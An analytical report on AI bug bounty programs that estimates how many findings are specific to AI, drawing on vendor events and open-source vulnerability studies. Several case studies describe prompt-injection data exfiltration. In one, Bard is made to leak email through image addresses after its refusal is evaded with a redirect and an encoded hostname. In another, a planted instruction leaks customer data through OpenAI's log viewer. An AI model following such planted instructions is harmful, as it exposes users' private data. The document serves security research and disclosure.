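No major vendor publishes the share of its findings that is specific to AI. Google paid $890,000 for AI findings in 2025, but that total is by product, so it may include rewards for ordinary login flaws as well as for prompt injections. The best substitutes are three studies of open-source AI software and the public findings from a few bounty events. Most of the flaws they describe are conventional, and the AI-specific share ranges from zero to about 35 percent depending on what a study counts.

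### How vendors label reports

Google uses one set of reward tables for abuse and security flaws in its AI products. Its criteria cover both traditional vulnerabilities and risks specific to AI (Google, 2024). Google has said that securing generative AI takes research "distinct from traditional vulnerabilities" (quoted in TechRadar), but its review of 2025 does not divide the AI reports into traditional and AI-specific ones.

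Microsoft asks researchers to file Copilot reports under the product label "Copilot, AI+ML, and LLMs." That label would cover both a Copilot page that shows a stranger's invoices to anyone who changes a number in the web address and a planted email that makes Copilot leak a file. Only the email attack depends on a model. To calculate the AI-specific share, Microsoft would have to classify each report individually.

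### Four findings from one Google event

In the summer of 2023, Google invited fewer than 20 researchers to attack its AI products at an event called LLM bugSWAT. Joseph Thacker, Justin Gardner and Roni Carta together earned about $50,000 of the roughly $87,000 Google paid for the event's 35 reports. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) describes four of their findings in enough detail to classify them.

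Thacker found a flaw in Bard, Google's chat assistant at the time. When a user uploaded a photo, the browser sent Bard the photo's storage path along with the question. Thacker uploaded a photo from one account and put its path into a request from a second account. Bard described the photo because the server did not check who owned it. Bard could also read text in images, so the flaw could have exposed the contents of an email if a user had uploaded a screenshot of it. An attacker would have needed the path of the victim's photo, which ended in a long string of letters and digits, and Carta does not explain how they might have obtained it.

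This is a conventional finding even though the data leaked through a model. A photo-sharing site with the same missing check would have shown the attacker the photo itself.

Carta looked at the Google Cloud console, the website where customers manage their cloud services. The event included the console because Google had added AI features to it. The console fetched data by sending queries to a server, each with a signature, a code that let the server detect changes. A signature cannot cover itself, so the server ignored signatures when it checked for changes. The researchers could therefore add any number of copies of a valid signature, and the server apparently checked every copy. A query with ten copies took 0.9 seconds, and one with a million took 109 seconds.

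An attacker could have sent thousands of these queries a minute to slow down part of the service. Carta expected, though, that Google would have added capacity while fixing the problem. The team asked for permission before running the largest tests. Google paid $1,000 for the flaw and a $5,000 bonus for the "coolest bug" of the event.

Another reward came after Thacker asked Google's engineers, who were in the room, how the server made its signatures. One of them looked up the code and found the secret key written directly into it, as a sentence instead of a random string. The engineers debated in front of the team whether this deserved a reward, since an outsider probably could not have guessed the sentence, but they paid $1,000.

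The most valuable finding came in September, after Google had extended the competition and connected Bard to Gmail, Drive and other services. Carta noticed that Bard displayed markdown images and tried to get it to put the text of an email into an image's address. The content security policy blocked outside servers but allowed googleusercontent.com, a domain that includes servers run by Google Cloud's customers, so Gardner set up a server there.

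Bard then refused every request that mentioned this domain. Gardner got around this with a google.com address that redirected the browser to his server, and the team encoded part of the server's name to disguise it. Bard wrote the image address, the browser loaded it, and the server received the latest email in the inbox. Google paid $20,000 and a $1,337 bonus.

This finding is only partly specific to AI, because it needed both a model that would copy private email into a web address and a policy that allowed a domain open to Google's customers. In Carta's demonstration, the researchers typed the instructions themselves, but a real attacker would have had to plant them somewhere Bard would read them. Thacker had separately found a similar leak using Google Docs with Johann Rehberger and Kai Greshake, and their article's title describes it as going from prompt injection to data exfiltration.

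| Finding | Reward | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bard described another user's image | Not stated | Conventional |
| Repeated signatures slowed Google Cloud | $1,000 and a $5,000 bonus | Conventional |
| Signing key written into the code | $1,000 | Conventional |
| Bard leaked email through an image | $20,000 and a $1,337 bonus | Mixed |

Three of the four findings are conventional, but the mixed one, the email theft, earned 75 percent of the $28,337 in rewards that Carta lists. The team earned $50,000 in total, and the other $21,663 presumably includes the reward for the image flaw, a third bonus, and findings the article leaves out. Findings that depended on a model, including the email theft, could therefore account for anywhere from 43 to 86 percent of the team's earnings, depending on how much of that $21,663 went to conventional findings.

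The four findings are a small sample, and the team chose which ones to write about. They make up about a ninth of the event's reports, although the team earned more than half of the event's payouts. Still, the sample shows that an AI total can include flaws unrelated to AI. Google paid $7,000 for the two flaws in the Cloud console and reports that money under "Generative AI" in its review of the year.

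### Files left in Gemini's sandbox

Carta and Gardner returned to the Las Vegas event in 2024, and Google gave them early access to a new version of Gemini, Bard's successor, which could write Python programs and run them in a sandbox. Escaping the sandbox could earn $100,000. Carta (2025) recounts in *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* that, at a Google employee's suggestion, the pair instead looked inside the sandbox for anything outsiders should not see.

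The researchers did not have to trick the model, because the web page let users edit a program before running it. They wrote one that listed the sandbox's files and found a 579-megabyte executable. The sandbox had no internet connection, so they printed the file on the page as text, one piece at a time, and reassembled it on their own computer.

The file contained some of Google's source code, including code that Gemini used to call services such as Google Flights. Exposing this code was harmless, since Google's security team had approved it before the launch. The leak was a set of files that define the format of Google's internal messages. Some described the categories into which Google sorts user data, and others described login credentials. These files contained no user data, but Google treats them as highly confidential.

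An automatic step in Google's build process had added these files in case the program needed them to enforce internal rules. The program did not need them, and nobody had noticed the addition. This is a conventional finding, since the same mistake could happen on any website that runs visitors' code. Google named the pair the event's most valuable hackers. Carta does not say how much they earned.

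They also tried an attack that did depend on the model. When a user asks about flights, Gemini writes a plan, then writes a program and runs it in a sandbox that can contact Google Flights. The sandbox behind the page's "run" button could not contact such services. The researchers planted instructions in the planning step to get their own code into the more privileged sandbox, and this appeared to work occasionally. They hoped to reach a function that might read files on Google's internal systems, but Google's engineers found that programs in the sandbox could not call it.

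This attempt did not lead to a finding, so no count of flaws includes it. But it suggests one reason why counts may favor conventional findings. The researchers could retrieve the leaked files every time, while the injection depended on chance, and they needed Google's help to find out whether it was dangerous.

### What Microsoft found at Zero Day Quest

Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2026* (2026) describes the results of its hacking event only in general terms. Many findings involved weaknesses in identity controls, which decide who a user is and what they may do, or in tenant isolation, which keeps each customer's data and programs separate. Combined with other flaws, these weaknesses could have let an attacker starting from their own account affect other customers. SC Media's *Microsoft awards $2.3 million in Zero Day Quest hacking contest* lists the same types of critical findings as Microsoft: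 exposed credentials, chains of server-side request forgery, and access from one customer's systems to another's.

These flaws are all conventional, and neither account mentions prompt injection. This is some evidence that researchers who attack a large company's cloud and AI services mostly find familiar mistakes.

But Microsoft counts cloud and AI flaws together, so the list may mainly describe its cloud. Microsoft (2025) also combined Copilot and cloud flaws from the first event. The categories can also hide a model's role in a finding that combines AI and conventional flaws. The SearchLeak attack began with instructions to Copilot, but a reviewer could reasonably file it under server-side request forgery because a Bing server fetched an address that the attacker had supplied.

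### Sorting 529 flaws by cause

For *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues counted flaws in the open-source software that people use to build and run language models, including chat interfaces, training tools and agent frameworks. They searched GitHub for popular, active projects and collected 4,157 records of flaws in them from vulnerability databases, security companies and huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. They removed records that were irrelevant, duplicated or older than ChatGPT, then read the remaining 597 and kept 529 from 77 projects.

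Two of the researchers classified flaws independently, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed only moderately on the first tenth of the flaws, so they clarified their rules and practiced. They then agreed on nearly all of the next tenth, which means they applied the same definitions consistently, though other researchers might choose different ones.

Of the 529 flaws, 431, or 81.5 percent, were classified as traditional. The largest group, with 121, was path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file name containing directions such as "go up one folder" to reach files that should be off limits. Another 91 were injection flaws of the older kind, in which software runs an attacker's text as a command, and 76 were faulty access controls.

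Wang and colleagues classify the other 98 flaws, or 18.5 percent, as LLM-specific. In 54 of these, software mishandled files that language models depend on, such as models, datasets and prompt templates. In 24, software used a model's output without checking it. For example, LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, ran model-generated Python code, so an attacker who could influence the model could run commands on the server. Another 16 flaws were in the tools developers use to manage models, and four were in software that spreads training over several machines.

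About two thirds of the flaws in the sample (348 of 529) came from Huntr, a bug bounty platform. But those reports concerned open-source projects, not commercial products such as ChatGPT or Copilot.

### The same flaws under two sets of labels

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026, found by searching for terms such as "llm," "openai" and "langchain." Advisories usually name the coding mistake behind the flaw, using a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration. The most frequent entries were code injection, command injection and deserialization of untrusted data (rebuilding a saved object from a file that an attacker may have altered).

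All of these mistakes are older than language models, and the researchers found no LLM-specific weakness in the code, so the AI-specific share by that measure is zero.

They then drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 whose software was clearly or possibly related to language models. Two of the researchers labeled each advisory using a list of ten risks for language model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. An advisory could have several labels. The most common label was supply chain, which covers weaknesses in the components an application depends on. It applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power to act, applied to 20, and prompt injection applied to 18.

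The code labels miss these risks because they describe only the last step of an attack. Suppose a bookshop's assistant can look up stock by running a command on the shop's server. A customer types a message that makes the model add a second command, and the server runs both. In the catalogue, this would be command injection, the same label it would have if the customer had typed the command into an ordinary search box. The label is correct, but it does not show that the command passed through a model.

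OWASP's supply chain label is weak evidence that a model was involved, because it also covers flaws in ordinary components. The labels for prompt injection, excessive agency and improper handling of a model's output are more informative. Many advisories had two or three of these labels. Counting each advisory once, about 29 of the 100 had at least one.

### Flaws that need a model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting a flaw only if a language model's behavior triggered it. The model might write code or a database query that other software runs, choose an action for an agent, or produce an answer that a program displays or processes unsafely.

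One study found 2,888 known flaws in the 230 open-source components that huntr listed as targets. Five security researchers read the records and traced each attack from the attacker's input to the damage, excluding cases with too little evidence. Only 116 flaws were related to language models, and 41 of these needed a model for the attack to work.

In 20 of the 41 cases, software ran code or expressions that a model had written. Seven involved database queries written by a model, seven involved an agent's actions, four involved displaying a model's answer, and three involved processing the answer in some other way. The other 75 flaws were in software related to language models but did not depend on a model.

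In the public vulnerability records that Ma and colleagues collected, 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51.2 percent, are rated critical. The study gives two sets of figures for how far this exceeds the share among other flaws. In the abstract, the gap is 15.5 percentage points over other flaws related to language models and 30.3 points over conventional ones. In the results section, the gaps are 28.8 and 35.1 points, possibly because the two passages use different comparison groups. The sample is also small enough that rating four flaws differently would change the critical share by about ten points.

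### How the definition changes the share

Unsafe model loading is the clearest example of a flaw that studies classify differently. Some model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, before the model processes any input. An attacker can publish a model with malicious code inside and wait for a developer to load it.

Wang and colleagues count 28 of these flaws as LLM-specific because language model software depends on model files. Ma and colleagues treat the same kind of flaw as conventional, since programmers knew such file formats were dangerous long before language models. Counting the 28 flaws as conventional reduces the LLM-specific share in Wang and colleagues' study from 18.5 to 13.2 percent.

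The same objection applies to the 16 flaws in tools for managing models. In one of them, a user at one company could edit or delete another company's saved prompts because the server did not check who owned them. Thacker found the same mistake in Bard's image uploads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these flaws come from traditional weaknesses but count them as LLM-specific because of what the flaws affect.

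Prompt templates are another disputed case. A template is text with blanks that software fills in to make a prompt for a model. Some template software can also run commands, so an attacker who supplies a template may be able to run code on the server. Wang and colleagues count seven such flaws as LLM-specific, but the advisory for one in the spacy-llm package labels it ordinary code injection. Ma and colleagues' rule would exclude any of these attacks that works without an answer from a model.

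| What counts as AI-specific | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Wang and colleagues call LLM-specific | 98 of 529 | 18.5% |
| The same, without unsafe model loading | 70 of 529 | 13.2% |
| Also without management tools and distributed training | 50 of 529 | 9.5% |
| Only software that trusts a model's output | 24 of 529 | 4.5% |
| Flaws that need a model, among all those Ma and colleagues collected | 41 of 2,888 | 1.4% |
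| Flaws that need a model, among those related to language models | 41 of 116 | 35.3% |

The 4.5 percent row most closely matches the definition of an AI-specific finding given at the start. That share might be slightly too low, because it excludes six flaws that involved loading documents for a model to search, and some of those attacks may have worked through the documents' text. Adding all six would raise the share to 5.7 percent.

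The last two rows count the same 41 flaws as a share of different totals. Many of the 230 components on huntr's list are general tools for machine learning or computing, so most of their flaws have no connection to language models. Including those flaws makes the AI-specific share look tiny. Without them the share is 35 percent, but the researchers selected the remaining group for its connection to language models. Ma and colleagues also cite an earlier collection of 1,229 flaws in which only 11, or 0.9 percent, needed a model.

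Under a strict definition, therefore, roughly 1 to 6 percent of the findings in open-source software around language models are specific to AI. These studies use overlapping databases and probably include some of the same flaws, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The share is probably higher in commercial assistants. Much of the software in these studies is for training or managing models and gives attackers few chances to feed text to a model, whereas an assistant that reads email and web pages gives them constant chances. But in the study by Wang and colleagues, counting only the 266 flaws in applications, agent frameworks and related tools would bring the share to just 9 percent, even if all 24 flaws involving a model's output were among them.

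One of the four findings the team published from the 2023 Google event needed a model, which suggests a higher figure for products. One more finding would change that 25 percent to either 20 or 40 percent. A reasonable guess is that findings that depend on a model, including mixed ones, are a substantial minority of valid reports on commercial assistants, but no public data can narrow this to a useful percentage.

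### Frequency and severity

These figures suggest that AI products mostly have the same kinds of flaws as other software. The evidence is strong for open-source tools, because it holds under every definition in the table except the one that counts only flaws related to language models, and even there most flaws are conventional. A company that builds an assistant and spends its whole security budget on prompt injection would neglect most of the known ways to attack such software.

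Conventional flaws could also do considerable damage. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 language model services that anyone could reach over the internet. They found that 45.6 percent had at least one publicly known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely, and more than 70 percent of these flaws were of critical or high severity. Three popular programs accounted for over 90 percent of the vulnerable services. Many operators could presumably have protected themselves by installing an update.

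Another view is that the AI-specific minority matters more than its size suggests, because these flaws are severe and hard to fix. The main evidence for severity is that 51.2 percent of the 41 flaws were critical. But nearly half of the 41 involved software that ran code written by a model, which can give an attacker control of a server. Flaws in chat assistants more often leak private data or plant a false memory. Some of those are critical too, such as SearchLeak, but Tenable rated its memory attack on ChatGPT as medium. The critical share for assistants could therefore be quite different.

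Google's rewards from 2023 fit this view better. Before bonuses, Google paid $20,000 for the email theft and $1,000 for each of the flaws in the Cloud console. A vendor knows what a flaw could have exposed, so a reward is a fair indication of how seriously it took the report. The comparison rests on three rewards, though, and OpenAI paid Harel $6,500 for a cache deception attack that didn't involve a model.

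Ma and colleagues measured how hard the flaws are to fix by giving them to 20 combinations of five AI repair tools and four models. A repair succeeded only if it stopped every test attack and left the software's normal functions working. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8 percent of the flaws that needed a model and 36.6 percent of the other flaws related to language models. The developers' own repairs were also larger for the flaws that needed a model, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for the others.

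In one example, LlamaIndex let a model write database queries, and an attacker could get the model to write one that created files on the server. A repair tool blocked queries containing dangerous words such as "attach," but this also blocked harmless queries that used the word as a name. The developers instead used the database's own permission system, which refuses the dangerous action however the query is worded.

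This is weaker evidence about human engineers, who may find different repairs difficult. The gap also nearly disappeared for the most successful combination, which repaired 54 percent of the flaws that needed a model and 56 percent of the others. The odds of repairing a flaw that needed a model were 42 percent lower before any adjustment, and about 22 percent lower after the researchers adjusted for all the factors they considered. They give no margin of error for the adjusted figure.

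ChatGPT's history is better evidence that these flaws can be hard for a vendor to fix. OpenAI took hours to patch the web flaws that Nagli and Masas found, but Rehberger's methods for leaking data through images still worked more than two years after his first report.

AI-specific flaws thus appear to be less common but harder to eliminate, though some attacks that exploit them can be stopped easily. LlamaIndex's developers could rely on ordinary database permissions instead of making the model trustworthy. Google could have stopped the email theft in Bard by removing its customers' servers from the list of allowed image sources. ShadowLeak had no such easy fix because the agent needed access to both email and the web to do the research its user had asked for.

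## What does the public record leave out?

OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the launch of its safety program in March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Researchers have published accounts of only a few. Those accounts probably aren't representative, because program rules keep some kinds of flaw private and researchers have reasons to publicize others.

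### Flaws outside the rules

Some flaws never become bounty reports because a program excludes them. Four of the main vendors exclude most problems with what a model writes. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations from its security program and provides an email address for reporting them instead. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* generally offer no payment for content problems, though people can report them in the same portal as "AI derived harm." Google's AI program does not cover hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. OpenAI excludes ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable impact on safety or abuse.

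Programs also pay little for risks that a vendor handles with a warning. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a report earns a reward only if it leads to a change in code or configuration. Microsoft generally pays nothing if it only updates its documentation, and Anthropic may pay $100. These rules probably affect AI-specific findings more than conventional ones. A vendor can add a missing ownership check in code, but it may respond to a prompt injection report by telling users to connect only trusted sources, as Cursor did. Bounty statistics may therefore understate the share of findings that are specific to AI.

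Bug bounty programs can also exclude newly acquired products. Google typically pays nothing for flaws in the products of a company it bought less than six months ago, and Microsoft excludes recent acquisitions. Researchers therefore have less reason to test these products soon after the purchase, when the new owner knows least about their code.

A flaw that a company rejects as out of scope may still become public if someone outside the company publishes it. OffSeq's *ZDI-26-305*, an automated summary of an advisory from April 2026, reports that OpenAI reproduced a flaw in Codex but rejected it as out of scope because it was not in the default product. The Zero Day Initiative published the advisory anyway and rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10. A researcher working alone might have given up after the rejection.

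### Vendors with no rules for AI

Many smaller vendors have no rules for AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors from the product lists of the research company Gartner. It found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies.

They sorted the vendors into three profiles:

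| Profile | Vendors | What a researcher with an AI flaw finds |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Rules that mention AI flaws, or a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 | A way to report security flaws, but no policy on AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | No channel at all (96 vendors), or a refusal of AI reports (7) |

A silent vendor may still accept reports. Cursor, for example, is in the silent group and has fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. But a researcher cannot tell in advance whether a silent vendor will accept a report, so they may choose to test another company's product.

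The silent and restrictive groups make up 83 percent of the vendors but surely account for a much smaller share of AI use, since the largest companies have programs. Only 8 percent of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 percent of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, so the record is probably thinnest for specialist business tools. Some of these figures are out of date, because the study's data end in August 2025, when OpenAI still sent many AI issues to a channel that paid nothing.

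Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with academic research and with about 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures, all involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26 percent of these incidents, and misinformation for another 15 percent. Only 5 percent of vendors accept reports of such problems, so bounty reports will contain very little about them. The database relies heavily on news coverage, though, so it is biased toward visible failures and probably misses flaws that vendors fix quietly.

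The academic papers came from four security conferences. The abstract gives their number as 260, but the main text gives 359, so percentages based on them are uncertain. More than half of the papers were about technical attacks on models, such as poisoning the training data or copying a model by querying it. Vendors' policies have a similar technical focus but came later. Researchers published the first model-copying attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Before then, few programs clearly accepted reports of AI flaws, so the early record is especially thin.

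### Who may publish, and when

Once a researcher has filed a report, the vendor's terms affect whether the public hears about it.

| Vendor | When a researcher may publish | Vendor's consent | Risk of publishing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After a fix, on an agreed date | Needed | Loss of the reward |
| Google | After reasonable notice | Not needed | Usually no reward |
| Microsoft | Outline after a fix, attack details 30 days later | Not needed after those dates | Returning the reward, exclusion from the program |
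| Anthropic | After written confirmation | Needed | Loss of the promise not to sue |

According to SiliconANGLE (2023), OpenAI's original rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until its security team authorized release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of the report. SecurityWeek reports that the newer safety program follows the security program's rules, with some additions. In a November 2025 policy, OpenAI asks people not to share details while it works on a fix and offers to agree on a disclosure date afterwards.

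Bugcrowd's standard terms are stricter and require researchers to get the company's permission to publish anything they submit, even a duplicate or rejected report, unless a program's own rules differ. Bugcrowd also lists the amounts it pays researchers as an example of confidential information, which may be why so many write-ups about OpenAI don't mention money.

Google gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and it "expects to be held to the same standard." It also encourages all researchers to set deadlines. But Microsoft withdraws reward eligibility from anyone who imposes a deadline for a fix.

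Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives them written permission. It sets no time limit for giving that permission.

OpenAI allows itself more freedom in disclosing flaws it finds in other companies' software. It commits to no strict timeline and may in some circumstances inform government bodies or the public without the other company's consent.

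These terms make accepted but unfixed flaws the hardest to learn about, because the researcher could still lose a reward by publishing. Researchers can usually publish after a fix, and after a refusal they have no reward to lose. Rehberger, for example, published the Colab report for which Google paid nothing. The record therefore contains too many refusals, which makes vendors look more dismissive than they are, and too few long-open flaws, which makes them look quicker to fix flaws than they are.

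### Duplicates and researchers who stay away

The public record leaves out duplicate reports, which makes flaws seem harder to find than they are. If thirty people report the same flaw in an assistant, the first may eventually publish an article, but the other twenty-nine reports remain hidden as duplicates. The number of duplicates is evidence of how easily an attacker might have found the flaw, and without it readers cannot tell this flaw from one that only a single expert could find.

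If the vendor had already found a flaw itself, there may be no public account of it. Microsoft's guidelines contradict themselves on whether an outside report of such a flaw can earn a reward. One passage requires the flaw to be unknown to Microsoft, while another allows payment to the first outside reporter if Microsoft knew about the flaw but had not released a fix.

Other researchers avoid the platforms. Katie Moussouris told TechTarget in 2023 that the best researchers refuse to sign confidentiality agreements in return for pay that is not guaranteed. The researcher requilence reported by email because of Bugcrowd's terms, and Tenable told OpenAI that it could not use Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd advises researchers to report an out-of-scope flaw directly to the company if they want to keep the right to publish it.

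These researchers are more likely to publish, but their findings have no status, severity rating or reward from a bounty platform. Their findings are therefore missing from counts of bounty reports and overrepresented in counts of articles. If Moussouris is right about who refuses, bounty statistics also understate what the most skilled researchers can find.

### Fixes without a CVE

A vendor can fix a flaw without announcing it, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak before telling Radware. A CVE would create a permanent public record, but OpenAI's policy is generally not to assign one to a flaw on its own servers. It assigns CVEs to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, if someone outside its normal security process found them. It does not assign them to jailbreaks, configuration mistakes or extra layers of protection.

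This policy has a practical basis, since people use a CVE to find out which version of a program to replace, and users of a website have nothing to install. But ChatGPT runs mostly on OpenAI's servers, so the policy leaves out many of the flaws researchers have found in it, including ones that allowed account takeovers through the cache.

OpenAI has published at least three CVEs under its own name, all in 2026. NIST's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* describes a flaw in the Atlas browser that could have exposed a user's browsing history through a fault in OpenAI's forum. MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026) concerns the Codex desktop app for Mac, which loaded images from outside addresses and so could leak data in the same way as the chat assistants. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) describes a flaw that made Codex treat some dangerous commands as safe. According to Zero Day Initiative, that flaw came from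 the Pwn2Own contest, so at least one of the three CVEs did not come from a bounty report.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592* describes another Codex flaw and is probably a fourth, since its number directly follows one that OpenAI assigned. The full total may be higher, because others can also record flaws in OpenAI's products. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE catalogue, assigned the number for the Codex flaw described in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026). It reserved the number in September 2025 but did not publish the entry until April 2026, 200 days later, so a count at the end of 2025 would have missed it.

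Codex may appear most often in OpenAI's entries because it runs on users' computers and therefore qualifies for CVEs, rather than because it is the company's least secure product. Comparing companies by their CVE counts would also be misleading. Microsoft has assigned CVEs to Copilot flaws that it fixed on its own servers, so it would appear to have more flaws than OpenAI partly because it records more of them.

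When a vendor fixes a flaw the day after it is reported and nobody writes about it, the public sees neither the flaw nor the quick response. A researcher who waits six months for a fix has more reason to publish. Published repair times may therefore be longer than typical ones. This would partly offset the omission of flaws that vendors still haven't fixed, which makes repairs look faster than they are.

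### A flaw that became known because Bugcrowd refused it

PromptArmor's report on OpenAI's log viewer shows how much the public record can depend on a researcher's decision to publish. To test the viewer, PromptArmor built a mock tool for checking bank customers' identities. The tool gave a model a customer's passport details and finances, along with internet text that contained a planted instruction. The model followed the instruction and wrote an image address that included the customer's data.

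A second model checked the tool's answer and blocked it, so the image did not load in the tool, and the conversation was flagged for human review. But when a developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer displayed the blocked answer and loaded its image, which sent the customer's data to the attacker.

Removing images from the application's own answers would not have helped either, because the log kept the original answers. PromptArmor notes that a user who receives a strangely empty answer may click "thumbs down," which can also lead a developer to open the log. PromptArmor found the same weakness in the pages where developers preview new assistants and in a starter app that OpenAI provides.

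Bugcrowd closed the report as "not applicable" before OpenAI saw it, and OpenAI reopened it after PromptArmor published an article. PromptArmor acknowledged that reviewers have trouble fitting prompt injections into existing categories.

PromptArmor's timeline ends in January 2026 with a fix underway, so the flaw is acknowledged but not confirmed as fixed. A CVE is unlikely to show whether it was fixed, since the viewer is a web page on OpenAI's servers. The July CVE for the Codex app concerned a similar flaw in a different product.

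Bugcrowd's standard terms cover "not applicable" reports, and PromptArmor does not mention having permission to publish. If PromptArmor had not published, its report might still be closed. Other researchers may have accepted similar rejections, and nobody outside Bugcrowd and its customers can count them. The public record therefore cannot show how often a first review wrongly rejects a real flaw. Published cases are a poor guide to the rate because researchers who know a rejection was correct have little reason to write about it.

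### Findings with names

Security companies also publish to attract customers. They give their findings names such as EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, which make them easier to remember and report on. Mindgard told OpenAI about a flaw in Codex on January 16, 2026 and published a notice four days later. Mindgard's *OpenAI Codex CLI Model Provider Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity and includes an invitation to book a demo. Seeking customers gives the company a reason to choose flaws that sound alarming, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

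Most rewarded flaws are probably less dramatic than the publicized ones. In the first days of OpenAI's program, most rewards were between $200 and $300, according to Fortune, although one researcher received $6,500. A security company is unlikely to give a $200 flaw a name or present it at a conference.

The public record can make AI-specific flaws look more common than they are, because researchers choose which findings to write about. Suppose a vendor receives 100 valid reports, 80 about conventional flaws and 20 about AI-specific ones. Researchers write about only 4 of the conventional flaws, because most are familiar, and 12 of the AI-specific ones. AI-specific flaws then make up 75 percent of the public findings, although they were only 20 percent of the valid reports.

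Scope rules exclude many AI-specific problems from vendors' statistics, so someone who reads bounty totals may underestimate the AI-specific share. Articles will tend to make readers overestimate it, and the two biases do not cancel out because they affect different sources.

Articles can also make attacks seem more reliable than they are. A demonstration needs to work only once, and many write-ups, including the one on EchoLeak, give no success rate.

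### What vendors could publish

A vendor could correct much of this by publishing one line, without technical details, for every report it closes. A line might read: "email connector, AI-specific, high severity, accepted, reported March 3, fixed May 20, $4,000, six duplicates." Readers could then calculate the share of each kind of flaw, compare repair times and see which flaws many people had found. The vendor could hold back entries for unfixed flaws and publish only their number and age.

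This would take some work, mainly because the vendor would have to decide which flaws count as AI-specific and apply the same definition every year. There is precedent for this kind of openness. In April 2023, OpenAI's Bugcrowd page showed a running list of accepted flaws and payments, with an average reward of $1,287.50 for the first 14.

The list should include refused reports and the reason for each refusal. Otherwise, the public would still hear about refusals only from researchers who disagree with them. To find mistakes like the one in PromptArmor's case, a vendor could also have its engineers review a random sample of the reports its platform had closed. If they reviewed 200 and reopened six, the public would have its first estimate of the share of closed reports that describe real flaws, about 3 percent.
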